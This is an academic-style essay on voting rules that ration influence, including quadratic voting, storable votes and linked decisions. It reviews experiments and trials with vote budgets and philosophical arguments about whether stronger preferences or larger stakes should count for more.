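Quadratic credits are a recent member of a family of rules that limit how much influence each person can use. The simplest rule gives each person a fixed number of credits to divide among the issues at one credit per vote. Each extra vote for the park is then worth 4*p* to Ann and each extra vote for the library 3*p*, so she puts all 100 on the park. Her ballot shows which issue she cares about most, but not how much more she cares about it.

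Even this can do better than ordinary voting. In an example from Hortala-Vallve's *Qualitative Voting* (2007), Anna and John are going on a first date and want above all to be together. Anna wants a horror film and an Italian restaurant, and John wants a comedy and sushi. Voting on each question separately gives two ties. If Anna cares more about the film and John more about dinner, each puts all their votes on their own priority and gets it. Hortala-Vallve proves that with two voters, two issues, and independent stakes that are equally likely to take any of their possible values, no rule that gives people no reason to lie does better on average. With three voters, the proof requires each person's stakes in the two issues to differ enough. The result also depends on people knowing little about each other. As they learn more, they vote more strategically, and there may be no settled way for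 them to vote.

Casella (2005), in *Storable votes*, spreads the budget over time, with bodies like the Governing Council of the European Central Bank in mind, which regularly decides whether to change interest rates. Each member gets one new vote at every meeting and can cast it or save it. In her simplest case there are two members and two meetings, a coin toss breaks ties, and each member's stake is equally likely to lie anywhere between strongly against and strongly for. The best plan is to vote at the first meeting if your stake, for or against, is at least half the maximum, and otherwise to save the vote.

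Under ordinary voting, each member gets the result they want three times in four. With storable votes, this rises to seven times in eight at the first meeting when they care a lot and falls to five in eight when they care little. At the second meeting it is still three in four on average. Over both meetings, each member's expected benefit, measured relative to deciding everything by coin toss, is an eighth higher than under ordinary voting. A rule that always followed the larger total stake would make it a third higher. Members don't need much skill to gain from storable votes, since in this case any cut-off between the two extremes improves on ordinary voting.

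Casella's proof of a gain covers two voters. With more, she finds counterexamples, though her analysis suggests that gains should hold if there are enough voters, their preferences are not too polarised, or the committee meets for long enough. In a later version by Casella et al. (2006), members get their whole budget at the start and spread it over several decisions. The 2005 model assumes that all members draw their stakes from the same probability distribution, so a vote is worth the same to everyone on average. If one member cared ten times as much as the rest about everything, no one could tell from the votes.

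Hylland and Zeckhauser proposed the square-root rule in 1979, before quadratic voting, for deciding how much to spend on public goods. Lalley and Weyl describe quadratic voting as a simpler version for yes-or-no decisions. As Tideman and Plassmann explain the 1979 scheme, the government proposes an amount for each good and gives every citizen the same number of influence points. Spending *a* points on a good moves its amount up or down by √*a* units. Suppose a unit is 1,000 dollars, and Ann values another unit at 4 for the park and 3 for the library. With 100 points, she spends 64 to ask for 8,000 dollars more for the park and 36 to ask for 6,000 more for the library. The government adds up all the requests, revises the amounts and asks again, until the requests cancel out.

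Every request is certain to move the amount, so nobody has to guess how close a vote will be. This is an advantage over spending credits on yes-or-no questions, where Ann's votes also reflected her guesses. The scheme still gives each person the weight 1/‖*u*‖, and it adds a way to manipulate the agenda. Accurate Democracy's *Voting rules for setting budgets* describes a majority that puts 36 points behind a department while its opponents put 16 against it, so the budget rises by 6 − 4 = 2 units. If the majority splits the department into four items, it can put 9 points on each and its opponents 4, and the budgets rise by 4 × (3 − 2) = 4 units in total, twice as much for the same number of points.

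Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, limit how often people may make each claim about their preferences. In their example, a council chooses between two options for two people. Each person favors one option with a stake of 1 or 2, and the four possibilities are equally likely. When the two disagree, the council would like to side with whoever has the larger stake, but if it asks about a single decision, both will claim a 2. So it asks about many such decisions at once and requires each person to claim a strong preference for the first option on exactly a quarter of them, a weak one on another quarter, and likewise for the second option. It then decides as if the claims were true.

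Ann can now call a weak preference strong only by calling a strong one weak elsewhere, and she would then lose more often where it matters more to her. She has to mislabel a few decisions if her true preferences don't fall exactly into quarters, but their share shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows. On about a quarter of all decisions, two people disagree with different strengths, and the stronger preference now decides instead of a coin toss. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that the method works for any decision rule that is efficient on average, meaning that no other rule would raise somebody's expected utility without lowering anyone else's. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"*, later found that one bound in the 2007 paper was too tight, but the theorem holds with a looser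 one.

This is consistent with Hortala-Vallve's proof that no rule without money always reaches the largest total, because Hortala-Vallve wanted rules that work without knowing how each person's stakes are distributed, and Jackson and Sonnenschein's council already knows this. The council must also know how stakes compare between people. Suppose it believes that Ann's stakes are 10 or 20 and Bob's are 1 or 2. If it writes those numbers into the rule, Ann will win every dispute. If it writes 1 and 2 for both of them, each will win about half. Neither has a reason to lie under either version, so their reports will not show the council which version is right.

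### Gains within each person's own priorities

Equal budgets can make both voters better off, and showing this requires no common unit of utility. Suppose Ann and Bob disagree about two issues, with stakes of 3 and 1 for Ann and 1 and 3 for Bob. If each has one vote per issue, both votes tie, and after two coin tosses each can expect to win half of their total stake, or 2. With 100 credits each under quadratic voting, Ann casts 9.5 votes on the first issue and 3.2 on the second, and Bob does the reverse. Each wins the issue they care more about, which is worth 3 to them.

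If we multiply all of Bob's stakes by a hundred, his votes stay the same, and he and Ann are both still better off than with the coin tosses, each judged by their own preferences. Moving from coin tosses to votes meets the Pareto criterion without anyone having to compensate anyone else. Hortala-Vallve likens this to trade between countries, which can both gain if each makes what it is relatively better at making. Casella and Gelman (2008) similarly describe storable votes as shifting each voter's chance of winning from issues that matter less to them to issues that matter more.

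The gain comes entirely from differences in priorities. If Bob's stakes were 3 and 1, like Ann's, both issues would still be ties and Ann and Bob would have nothing to trade. The same would be true even if Ann's stakes were 30 and 10, ten times Bob's.

People can also trade influence, to their opponents' disadvantage. Suppose Ann cares only about the park and Dan only about the library. Separately, each spends 100 credits to cast 10 votes on their own issue. If each agrees to spend 50 credits on the park and 50 on the library, together they cast 14.1 votes on each issue. Or they could cast 10 votes on each issue with half the credits. Georgescu and colleagues consider collusion the most worrying weakness of quadratic voting, with or without fixed budgets. Such deals are harder to detect than payments for votes, because the votes look the same as those of two people who care about both issues.

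A budget of votes can leave some people worse off than ordinary voting would. In the example with three issues, if Ann and Bob had one vote on each, a coin toss would settle the first and Ann would win the other two. She could expect to win 25 of the 30 units she has at stake, and Bob could expect to win half of his 1 unit. With credits she wins 20 and he wins 1, so she is worse off by her own standards. Casella's gains are expected gains for people who don't yet know which decisions will matter to them. Committee members in that position have a good reason to accept a budget of votes, but a resident who already knows that she cares about many more issues than her neighbours do has much less reason to accept one.

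## Experiments and trials with vote budgets

The gains that economists predict from vote budgets depend on people putting more votes where they have more at stake. Researchers have used laboratory experiments, online surveys and a few real decisions to test whether people do this and to measure how often the result differs from that of a majority vote. To judge whether a different result is better, they have to score it, and every score they have used assumes some common scale for different people's stakes.

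### Buying votes in the laboratory

For *One Man, One Bid*, Goeree and Zhang (2016) recruited 250 people at two universities in Zurich and put them in groups of three or eleven. In each of 40 rounds, a group chose between two options. A computer gave each participant a favourite option and a value for it, which was 10 points three times out of four and 70 points otherwise. Participants gained their value if their option won and lost the same amount if it didn't.

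In the first 20 rounds, each group decided both by majority vote and by buying votes. The total price rose with the square of the number of votes bought, nobody could buy more than ten, and each person got back the average of what the others had paid. The groups then chose one of the two methods for the remaining rounds.

Under majority voting, groups of three lost 22 per cent of the points they could have earned, and groups of eleven lost 28 per cent. When members bought votes, the losses were 7 and 13 per cent. Of the 20 groups of eleven, 18 chose to keep buying votes.

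In theory, participants in one version of the game should buy one vote if their value is 10 and seven if it is 70. Those with high values bought roughly the recommended number, but those with low values bought too many, perhaps because they overestimated their chance of deciding the result. Lalley and Weyl conclude from the laboratory evidence that votes are generally proportional to values, with some noise. Their summary seems too favourable to this experiment, which used only two values and in which votes understated the difference between them.

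Storable votes have also done well in the laboratory, where Casella et al. found that the gains matched theoretical predictions almost perfectly. In the working-paper version, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey add that participants cast more votes when they had more at stake, but didn't follow the theory's recommended strategies exactly.

Goeree and Zhang knew who cared more because they had assigned the values themselves. They paid everyone in a group at the same rate, so 70 points counted as seven times 10 points, whoever held them. This makes the comparison with majority voting straightforward, but it gives the experimenters a common unit for comparing preferences between people, which a council does not have.

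### Four propositions in California

For *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (2017), Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians through Mechanical Turk in May 2016 and asked for their real opinions on four propositions that campaigners were preparing for that year's state ballot. The propositions concerned bilingual classes, reporting undocumented immigrants, teachers' tenure, and public votes on large infrastructure projects. Participants said how they would vote on each, then divided 100 points among the four according to how important each was to them.

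The researchers removed careless answers, leaving 306 people who used storable votes and 313 who used a simplified quadratic ballot. The storable voters each had one extra vote to add to a proposition of their choice. The quadratic voters could cast four votes with a weight of 1, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5, or one with a weight of 2. The squared weights add up to between 4 and 4.5 in each case, so the ballot is close to an ordinary quadratic budget. To encourage serious voting, the researchers promised 250 dollars to an organisation supporting any proposition that passed.

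Most people could tell which issue mattered most to them. In the storable-vote group, 74 per cent put the extra vote on the proposition they had given the most points. But the quadratic voters concentrated their votes too much. Forty per cent of them cast a single heavy vote, when only 24 per cent should have, given their own points. Someone who gives the four propositions 50, 30, 10 and 10 points, for example, should cast two votes with a weight of 1.5 each.

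The form of the ballot also seems to affect how much people concentrate their support. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) reports an experiment on how residents would divide a public budget. Participants who distributed points typically gave at least half of them to projects in the district or category they identified with, while those who ticked the projects they approved of spread their support more widely.

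In both groups, all four California results were the same as under majority voting, though the quadratic tally on immigration was close, at 124.6 to 124.4. Because each group amounts to only one election, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 new electorates at random from each group's answers. They scored the results by adding up the points of everyone on the winning side of each proposition. On their scale, 0 per cent is the average score if coin tosses decided the results, and 100 per cent is the score if the side with more points always won.

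| Results with the votes people actually cast | Storable-vote group | Quadratic group |
|---|---|---|
| Score under majority voting | 72% | 95% |
| Score under the new rule | 80% | 98% |
| Electorates in which a minority won at least one proposition | 35% | 35% |
| Share of those electorates in which the total of points fell | 28% | 36% |

Both rules did better than majority voting on average, but the differences were not statistically significant. Majority voting scored very differently in the two groups mainly because of chance differences in opinion on immigration, so the table does not show which of the new rules is better. When Casella and Sanchez combined the groups and simulated voting, minorities won at least one proposition in 34 per cent of electorates under the quadratic rule and 18 per cent under storable votes.

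Minorities would probably win less often in a statewide vote. The simulated electorates had only about 300 voters, and the immigration vote was nearly tied, with a majority of 4 votes in one group and 6 in the other. At that size, chance typically moves the margin by about 16 votes. With millions of voters, chance would matter far less, and on any given proposition the two rules would either nearly always agree or nearly always disagree.

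The scores also depend on giving everyone 100 points. Suppose three people support a proposition and give it 25 points each, spreading the rest evenly over the other three propositions. One person opposes it and gives it all 100. By points, the opponent should win by 100 to 75. If everyone follows the theory, each supporter's vote has a weight of 1 and the opponent's has a weight of 2, so the proposition passes by 3 to 2, which counts as a mistake under this scoring.

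We could instead divide each person's stakes by ‖*u*‖, as the quadratic ballot does. The supporters' stakes would then add up to 1.5 and the opponent's to 1, so the same result would count as correct. Casella and Sanchez acknowledge that quadratic voting is automatically efficient by this measure if people vote as their simple model predicts.

### Credits compared with rating scales

Survey respondents usually rate how strongly they favour or oppose a policy on a fixed scale, known as a Likert scale. They can choose "very strongly" for everything, so several researchers have tested whether giving them a budget of credits is more informative.

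Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) surveyed about 3,200 registered American voters on ten policies in *Quadratic voting in the wild*. They randomly assigned people to a seven-point scale, a quadratic ballot with 100 credits, or the scale followed by the ballot. Answers on the scale often bunched at the ends. With credits, most people cast only a few votes on each policy, and they revised their answers about five times on average, compared with once on the scale. Quarfoot and colleagues take the revisions as a sign of careful thought, but some must also come from people running out of credits.

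At the end, people ticked the issues on which they wanted information about how to take action. Those who gave a policy the highest rating ticked its box 42.3 per cent of the time, and those who cast three or more votes for it did so 42.8 per cent of the time. The credits were more informative than the ratings only because they separated people within the second group, where those who cast four or more votes were more likely to tick the box than those who cast three. Ticking a box takes little effort, so this is weak evidence about what people would do.

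Quarfoot and colleagues also found surprisingly few people who cast no votes on an issue. Someone who casts seven votes on each of two issues spends 98 of her 100 credits, and the last two can buy only one vote on each of two other issues. She may cast these votes merely to use up her budget, but they will look like mild opinions.

Cheng and colleagues' *I can show what I really like* (2021) applies quadratic ballots to surveys that ask people to set priorities when resources are limited. Later researchers cite it, along with Quarfoot and colleagues' work, as evidence that such ballots measure people's preferences more accurately.

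In *Who cares?* (2024), Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten tested whether the credits people spend on an issue predict behaviour that requires some sacrifice. In October 2018 they asked 3,551 American adults from a nationally representative panel for their views on ten policies. One group answered on a Likert scale, a second also rated each issue's personal importance, and a third had 100 credits to spend on votes.

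Everyone then entered a lottery with 40 prizes of 100 dollars and said how much they would donate, if they won, to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them could write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. They could also change how much lottery money they would give a stranger after learning which campaign groups the stranger had supported.

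All three methods predicted behaviour to some extent, and credits did so most consistently. Donations to groups on either side of the gun debate rose more steeply with people's answers when they used credits, by 0.59 standard deviations of the amount donated between the lowest and highest answers. In the later tasks, the relationship between answers and behaviour was at least twice as strong with credits as with the Likert scale, while adding the question about importance strengthened it by at most half. But fewer people took part in these tasks, and the researchers could not rule out that credits and the importance question worked equally well there. They also lost more data with credits, 10 per cent against 4.

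People had only about a one per cent chance of winning a prize, so a promise to donate 50 dollars of it cost them about 50 cents on average. The results are therefore better evidence about small sacrifices than about large ones. The researchers later found that they could not legally use tax-exempt research money for political purposes, so they made no donations and paid the winners in full. This does not affect the comparison much, since people didn't know it when they answered.

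### Credits in real decisions

In 2018 Lalley and Weyl wrote that applications of quadratic voting to politics were still speculative and needed more small trials first. The next year, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used a quadratic ballot to rank spending bills. Legislators choosing among many bills are close to the voters in Lalley and Weyl's model, who spend credits on many small decisions. But to show how the credits changed the ranking, the same legislators would also have to rank the bills with ordinary votes.

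RadicalxChange, which promotes quadratic voting, reports in *Quadratic Voting in New York City* that 80 per cent of voters in one trial were satisfied with the process. About 18 per cent did not spend their whole budget, and RadicalxChange thinks some of them may not have understood the ballot. Some may also have had little at stake. A voter can show this on the ballot only by leaving credits unspent, but she gains nothing by doing so.

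*Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, by Bassetti, Chen and Dias, reports a pilot in Brisbane that tested whether credits would help councillors follow public opinion. Residents gave their views on ten issues using either credits or a Likert scale, and councillors received a report based on one or the other. The researchers scored residents' preferences from 0 to 1. For each unit of that score, councillors' votes rose by 0.74 with credits and by 0.71 with the Likert scale. The difference was not detectable, but with about 25 councillors, the pilot could have missed a modest effect.

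Optimism, a blockchain network, awards grants to projects that have already proved useful. Selected voters, called badgeholders, each have the same number of tokens to divide among the projects. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a study partly funded by the Optimism Foundation, reports that the first round used quadratic voting, with each project's grant proportional to the sum of the square roots of the tokens it received. The second round used the mean number of tokens, and the third and fourth used variants of the median.

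The quadratic rule rewards badgeholders who trade support, as Ann and Dan did with the park and the library. The later rules have weaknesses too. If ten badgeholders give a project 60 tokens each, and the mean leaves out anyone who gives nothing, five opponents can pull the mean down from 60 to about 40 by each giving a tiny fraction of a token. Opponents can lower a median in a similar way, and Yu and colleagues add that the median discards information about the strength of people's preferences.

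Yu and colleagues describe the changes as experiments, and Optimism used a different rule in each period instead of running two side by side, so the changes do not show that quadratic voting failed.

Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform, has used a related rule, quadratic funding, with real money since 2018. The rule sets a project's total funding at the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, and Gitcoin then scales the subsidies to fit the money available. Before scaling, a project receives 10,000 dollars if a hundred people each give one dollar, but 100 dollars if one person gives 100.

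Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, interviewed eight volunteers who managed funding rounds. Six complained that the rule favoured the most popular projects, and one said that it was "a little difficult to know what that signal means". Miller and colleagues think that people often donate for the sake of others they know, so a well-connected project can attract many donations even if few people benefit from it. They designed a new rule that accounts for connections between donors, and Gitcoin has used it in 89 per cent of rounds since its introduction. This shows that the people running the rounds prefer the new rule, but not that it measures strength of preference better.

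### Equal spending and equal concern

Cavaillé and colleagues consider it an open problem whether two people who each spend nine credits on a policy care about it equally. They point out that people may also mean different things by "extremely important". Casella and Sanchez likewise say that comparing intensities between people has "no fully satisfactory answer".

We can find out whether Ann votes according to her own priorities by comparing her ballot with how she divides 100 points, without knowing anything about Bob. We can see whether credits change a result by counting the same people's votes in two ways. It is much harder to find out whether equal spending by Ann and Bob reflects equal concern, because we would need a separate measure of concern that means the same thing for both of them. None of the scores in these studies provides one.

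Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara vote on a park and a library and spend their credits as theory recommends. The utility figures below are on a common scale that only we can see.

| | Stakes in park and library | Utility of one dollar | Votes from 100 credits | Division of 100 points | Willingness to pay, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 and 3 | 0.1 | 8 and 6 | 57 and 43 | 40 and 30 |
| Bob | 40 and 30 | 1 | 8 and 6 | 57 and 43 | 40 and 30 |
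| Cara | 40 and 30 | 0.1 | 8 and 6 | 57 and 43 | 400 and 300 |

Credits and points look the same for all three, so Casella and Sanchez's score would count them equally, although Bob and Cara have ten times as much at stake as Ann. Donations would distinguish Cara from Ann, so a study like Cavaillé and colleagues' could test whether people who cast the same number of votes also donate the same amount. Their study tested only whether people who cast more votes donate more on average. Even if equal votes always went with equal donations, Ann and Bob would still look identical, because Bob also feels ten times as strongly about money and would donate the same amount as Ann.

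In Cavaillé and colleagues' survey, nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay for women on the Likert scale, but when respondents voted with credits, the share of women among them rose steadily with the number of votes they cast for it. This is good evidence that votes respond to differences in what people have at stake. But the same pattern would appear if men and women cared equally about the ten policies overall and women ranked equal pay higher.

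Some indirect evidence also suggests that a credit is not worth the same to everyone. Credits predicted behaviour more strongly than the Likert scale but did not make the estimates more precise. Cavaillé and colleagues suggest that a budget of 100 may be too tight for some people and too loose for others, as we would expect if people differ in how much they have at stake overall. They have not yet tested how votes would change with a different list of policies, such as one that included a wealth tax.

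The Brisbane researchers prepared a sample report for councillors that showed each resident as a bubble, with a larger bubble for a stronger preference. A councillor who saw two bubbles of the same size would naturally conclude that the residents cared equally, but the ballots showed only that both had given the issue the same share of their budgets. To justify that conclusion, the researchers would need something like List's fixed link between utility and an outward sign.

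## Whether stronger preferences should count for more

If each bubble in the Brisbane report showed how strongly a resident felt, in the same unit for everybody, a councillor could see that Ann wants the park ten times as much as Bob wants the car park. The councillor would still have to decide whether that gives Ann a better claim, and better measurement cannot settle this because it is a question about what governments ought to do.

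### The intense minority

In *A Rejoinder*, part of a debate about his book *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Dahl (1957) asked whether any rule for social decisions can take account of cases in which a majority slightly prefers one option and a minority passionately prefers another. Political scientists call this the intensity problem. Dahl doubted in the book that anyone would apply majority rule to every such case, but concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule would solve the problem.

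Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, describe two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Three of them have mild preferences, but the fourth, Mr Smith, is exhausted, has listened to chamber music all afternoon, and badly wants to stay in and chat. Many people would let him have his way. Kendall and Carey agree that a political system should attend to strong feelings, but they deny that a preference should prevail just because it is intense. In their view, a government that ignores intense minorities becomes unstable and loses cooperation it needs. They complain that Dahl, too, had appealed to stability without giving an ethical reason for departing from majority rule.

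Stability is a poor guide to whose claim is better, because it favours whoever can cause trouble. It provides no reason to give more weight to the preferences of a group that feels strongly but suffers quietly.

Posner and Weyl's reason for giving stronger preferences more weight doesn't depend on anyone's capacity to cause trouble. Suppose 10,000 people value a park at 100 dollars each and 11,000 would each pay 2 dollars to avoid it. In a majority vote, the 11,000 block the park, although it would bring a net benefit of 978,000 dollars. Dollars are an imperfect measure of preference strength, but a dollar would have to be worth more than 45 times as much to the majority as to the minority for blocking the park to raise total utility.

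Another of their examples needs no comparison between people. A project brings 100 each to A and B and costs C 300, so it passes by two votes to one. Suppose three such projects come up, and each person takes C's place once. Each person gains 200 in total and loses 300. All three would have been better off, each by their own measure, if the group had rejected every project. This is a strong argument for counting intensity among people who take turns at losing. It does not extend to a group that always loses, because its members can complain only by comparing their losses with other people's gains.

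Some early assemblies took account of intensity without trying to measure it. Spartan citizens voted by shouting, and men shut in a nearby house, who could hear but not see the assembly, judged how loud each shout was, so a passionate minority could outshout a half-hearted majority. Posner and Weyl think modern substitutes, such as supermajority rules and judicial review, either protect minorities too little or let them block too much, because none matches a minority's power to its interest in the decision.

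### Power in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that people's power over any decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. By a stake they mean how much the decision affects a person's interests, meaning how well that person's life goes, so strong feelings alone do not entitle anyone to more power.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that democracies already roughly follow the principle that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. The people of a town decide about its streets, and people elsewhere have no vote. Each person alone decides what to believe, because nobody else has a stake in it. Equal votes suit national elections because everyone's stake in them is about the same. Where stakes are very unequal, Brighouse and Fleurbaey think equal power is disrespectful, because it subjects the people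 most affected to the will of those who are barely affected.

Voluntary voting may already give stronger preferences some extra weight. If a minority of 40 per cent has a great deal at stake and all its members vote, it wins whenever fewer than two thirds of the majority vote.

The principle also removes the majority cycle among Ann, Bob and Cara. Suppose the numbers below measure their interests in the same unit, and each person's vote between two options is weighted by the gap between their numbers for those options.

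| | Park | Playground | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Cara | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 5 | 4 |

Everyone ranks the options as before, but with weighted votes the park beats the playground by 10 to 4, the playground beats the car park by 3 to 2, and the park beats the car park by 10 to 3. The winning margin equals the difference between the two options' totals, so the results cannot form a cycle. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove this for any number of people. Their version first transforms the numbers so that a gain to a badly off person can count for more than the same gain to someone better off.

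Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a council could know these numbers and still need a vote, because officials often know roughly how much is at stake for people without knowing which side they are on. A new road clearly matters more to those who live beside it, but some of them may want it. This is a good argument, but the theorem takes the common unit for granted, as they acknowledge when they call the theorem another illustration of how interpersonal comparisons resolve the paradoxes of voting.

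### Strong wishes and weak claims

Brighouse and Fleurbaey define stakes as interests, which avoids saying that a wish deserves weight simply because it is strong. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, argues against that view with the example of a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man wants the monument more than adequate food, yet his claim to other people's help with it is weaker than a claim to help in getting enough to eat. Porter (2024), in *Enacted appreciation and the meta-normative structure of urgency*, explains that on this account an interest is urgent if its effect on someone's well-being changes what support other people owe them.

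John Rawls held that desires, however intense, are not in themselves reasons in matters of justice, any more than the strength of a conviction is evidence of its truth. The anthology *Preferences* prints this remark next to the opposing view that any creature's demand, however slight, ought to be satisfied for its own sake.

The believer may reply that nothing in his life matters more than the monument, and that people who rank food higher are imposing their own values on him. Scanlon admits that the reasons for preferring an objective standard of urgency, one that does not rest only on the preferences of those affected, "seem inconclusive and possibly circular".

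His example is most persuasive when people ask others to give something up for them. If the council is choosing between a park and a playground at the same cost, nobody's basic needs depend on the result, and it seems sensible to decide by strength of preference. If the choice is between a park and a clinic, a passionate gardener's preference should not outweigh that of a patient who has grown used to being ill.

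The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a different worry in 1981, when he argued against the view that society should make everyone equally well off. He imagined a man called Louis who deliberately cultivates expensive tastes, and so needs more money than his neighbours to be as satisfied as they are. A society that equalised welfare would have to take money from them to pay for his tastes. Weighting votes by intensity would create a similar problem. A resident who cultivated a strong desire for a new car park would have more influence than a neighbour who had learned to be content with either result.

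Few people would acquire a passion just for the extra votes, because a real passion also gives them more to lose. Many strong preferences also come from a person's upbringing or circumstances. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in 1989 that egalitarians should refuse to compensate people for their tastes only when they can fairly be held responsible for them, but a ballot does not show which tastes those are. Giving everyone the same number of voice credits avoids part of this difficulty, because someone who becomes more passionate about one issue and spends more credits on it has fewer left for the others.

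Some preferences are weak because people have given up hope of satisfying them. Sen argued that people who have been deprived for a long time often learn to want little and to take pleasure in small mercies. He cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half the widowers but very few of the widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region.

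Even if intensity could be measured perfectly, weighting votes by it would penalise people for this resignation. Suppose ten tenants have stopped hoping for repairs and each want them with a strength of 1, while three landlords oppose the cost with a strength of 5. The landlords win a weighted vote by 15 to 10, but the tenants win an ordinary one by 10 to 3. Equal votes have a clear advantage here, because a resigned person's vote counts as much as anyone else's.

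Defenders of preferences usually reply that we should count what the tenants would want if they were well informed and had real alternatives. That may be the right standard, but it can't be applied through a ballot, and an official who guesses what the tenants would want is substituting her own judgement for their preferences. Weighting votes by interests also does not fully solve the problem. Brighouse and Fleurbaey find it particularly difficult to say how a democracy should respond when women support decisions that confirm their own subordination. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby 2020) describes a possible spiral in which a disadvantaged person gets a heavier vote, uses it to elect a politician whose policies make him worse off, and so gets an even heavier vote at the next election.

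Even Harsanyi, whose theorem is the best-known argument for adding up utilities, would not count preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He based utilitarianism on goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person does not require us to help that person hurt someone else out of spite.

The traditional utilitarian reply is to count malicious pleasures anyway, since the victim's suffering will nearly always outweigh them. Whether it does depends on the size of the crowd. If 1,000 people would each gain 1 from seeing a man humiliated and he would lose 500, humiliating him increases total welfare. Excluding malicious pleasures gives the right answer however large the crowd, but somebody has to decide which pleasures are malicious. Opponents of California's ban on same-sex marriage might have called some of its supporters malicious, the supporters would have disagreed,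 and the secret ballot did not record anyone's reasons.

### An equal opportunity to influence the result

Laurence and Sher, who found that bought votes may or may not produce more total utility than majority rule, also object on grounds of democratic legitimacy. They propose that citizens should be consulted on major public decisions and have an equal opportunity to influence the outcome.

Suppose two countries go to war for equally good reasons, one by democratic decision and the other on the orders of an authoritarian government. Citizens of the second country can complain that nobody consulted them, even if they agree with the war. Drawing lots would treat everyone equally but ignore their views. Laurence and Sher call their formulation provisional and do not give it absolute priority over other values. They think it matters because people disagree about what is just and what will improve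 welfare, and the state then enforces the decision on everyone.

The requirement concerns opportunity, so it allows people to have unequal influence. If Ann and Bob are equally wealthy and she buys more votes because she cares more, Bob has no complaint, since he could have bought as many at about the same sacrifice. If their wealth is unequal, the poorer one could complain. Under quadratic voting, ten votes cost 100 dollars, which is one per cent of an income of 10,000 and a tenth of one per cent of an income of 100,000. If people are poor enough, the price excludes them as completely as a law against their voting would. Laurence and Sher see the less extreme cases as milder forms of the same injustice.

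Defenders of letting people buy votes can answer that influence is also unequal under majority rule, since the rich pay for campaigns and lobbyists. Posner and Weyl argue that selling votes would replace some of this spending and might reduce the influence of money overall. Laurence and Sher reply that nobody has shown this, and that inequality written into the voting rule is worse than informal inequality because it signals more strongly that society does not care whether everyone has an equal say. The second reply seems weaker, since a poor citizen might well accept a rule that looks worse if it gave her more influence. But those who want to sell votes do bear the burden of proof.

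Majority rule also gives members of a permanent minority little chance of winning. Laurence and Sher concede this, but point out that majority rule does not determine in advance who will be in the minority, whereas a price on votes disadvantages the poor in every election.

They compare public decisions to property. If you and I own something together and you say you should control it because you care about it more, I can answer that half of it is mine. But if we own a whole collection, we can agree that each of us will take the things we care about most, and neither gives up an equal claim. They think voting with an artificial currency works like this without favouring the rich, and they call it promising. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* starts from a similar idea, that each person's opinion should have equal weight.

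### Whether people with more at stake should get more credits

The philosophers Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed in 2014 that everyone should have the same total voting power and divide it among all the decisions that affect them. Giving everyone equal credits applies nearly the same principle and works well when people's overall stakes are similar. Angell and Huseby imagine three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. Under majority rule, all three fail. If each person has stakes of 10, 1 and 1 and receives 100 credits, they cast 9.9 votes for the proposal they care about most and about one against each of the others, so all three pass.

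It works less well when one person has more at stake in everything. Suppose Ann uses a wheelchair, and the ballot asks about a lift for the library, low-floor buses and ramps at road crossings. Her stake in each is 10, as in the earlier example with three issues. Bob cares only about the lift, which he opposes with a stake of 1 because he would like the money spent on books. He wins on the lift by 10 votes to 5.77.

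To match Bob's votes, Ann would have had to give up any influence over the buses and the ramps, while Bob gave up nothing he cared about. Laurence and Sher accept unequal votes between equally wealthy people because those people could have cast the same number of votes at the same sacrifice, which Ann and Bob could not. Equal credits meet the legitimacy requirement if opportunity means the number of votes a person can cast. If it also includes what a person must give up to cast them, equal credits fall short, though by less than bought votes would when wealth is very unequal.

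Goodin and Tanasoca suggest that having more interests is like having an expensive taste for voting power. That may be a fair description of someone who owns holiday homes in several counties, but it does not fit Ann, who did not choose to need ramps.

Angell and Huseby would weight each person's vote on each decision by how much it affects them, whatever weight they have on other decisions. A council could try to do this by giving more credits to people with more at stake. Votes rise with the square root of the budget, so budgets would have to be proportional to ‖*u*‖², the sum of a person's squared stakes. Ann's sum is 300 and Bob's is 1, so if he gets 100 credits, she must get 30,000. She then casts 100 votes for the lift against his 10, the same ratio as their stakes.

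To set those budgets, the council must already know that Ann's stakes are ten times as large as Bob's, but credits were supposed to make that comparison unnecessary. It can't rely on asking people, because everyone would gain by claiming larger stakes. Angell and Huseby acknowledge that an official body would find it very hard to collect the information and might invade people's privacy by trying. They also accept that rich people with many interests would sometimes get more influence than poor people, though they argue that a threat to a poor community's way of life may outweigh a billionaire's investment.

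Weighting people's votes by their stakes has an unwelcome precedent. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that states that denied the vote to people without property relied partly on the idea that only taxpayers had a stake in political decisions. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want a theory of justice to determine the stakes, and they lean towards a liberal egalitarian one. Angell and Huseby object that people disagree about justice and should settle such disagreements democratically, which they cannot do if the weights already assume one theory.

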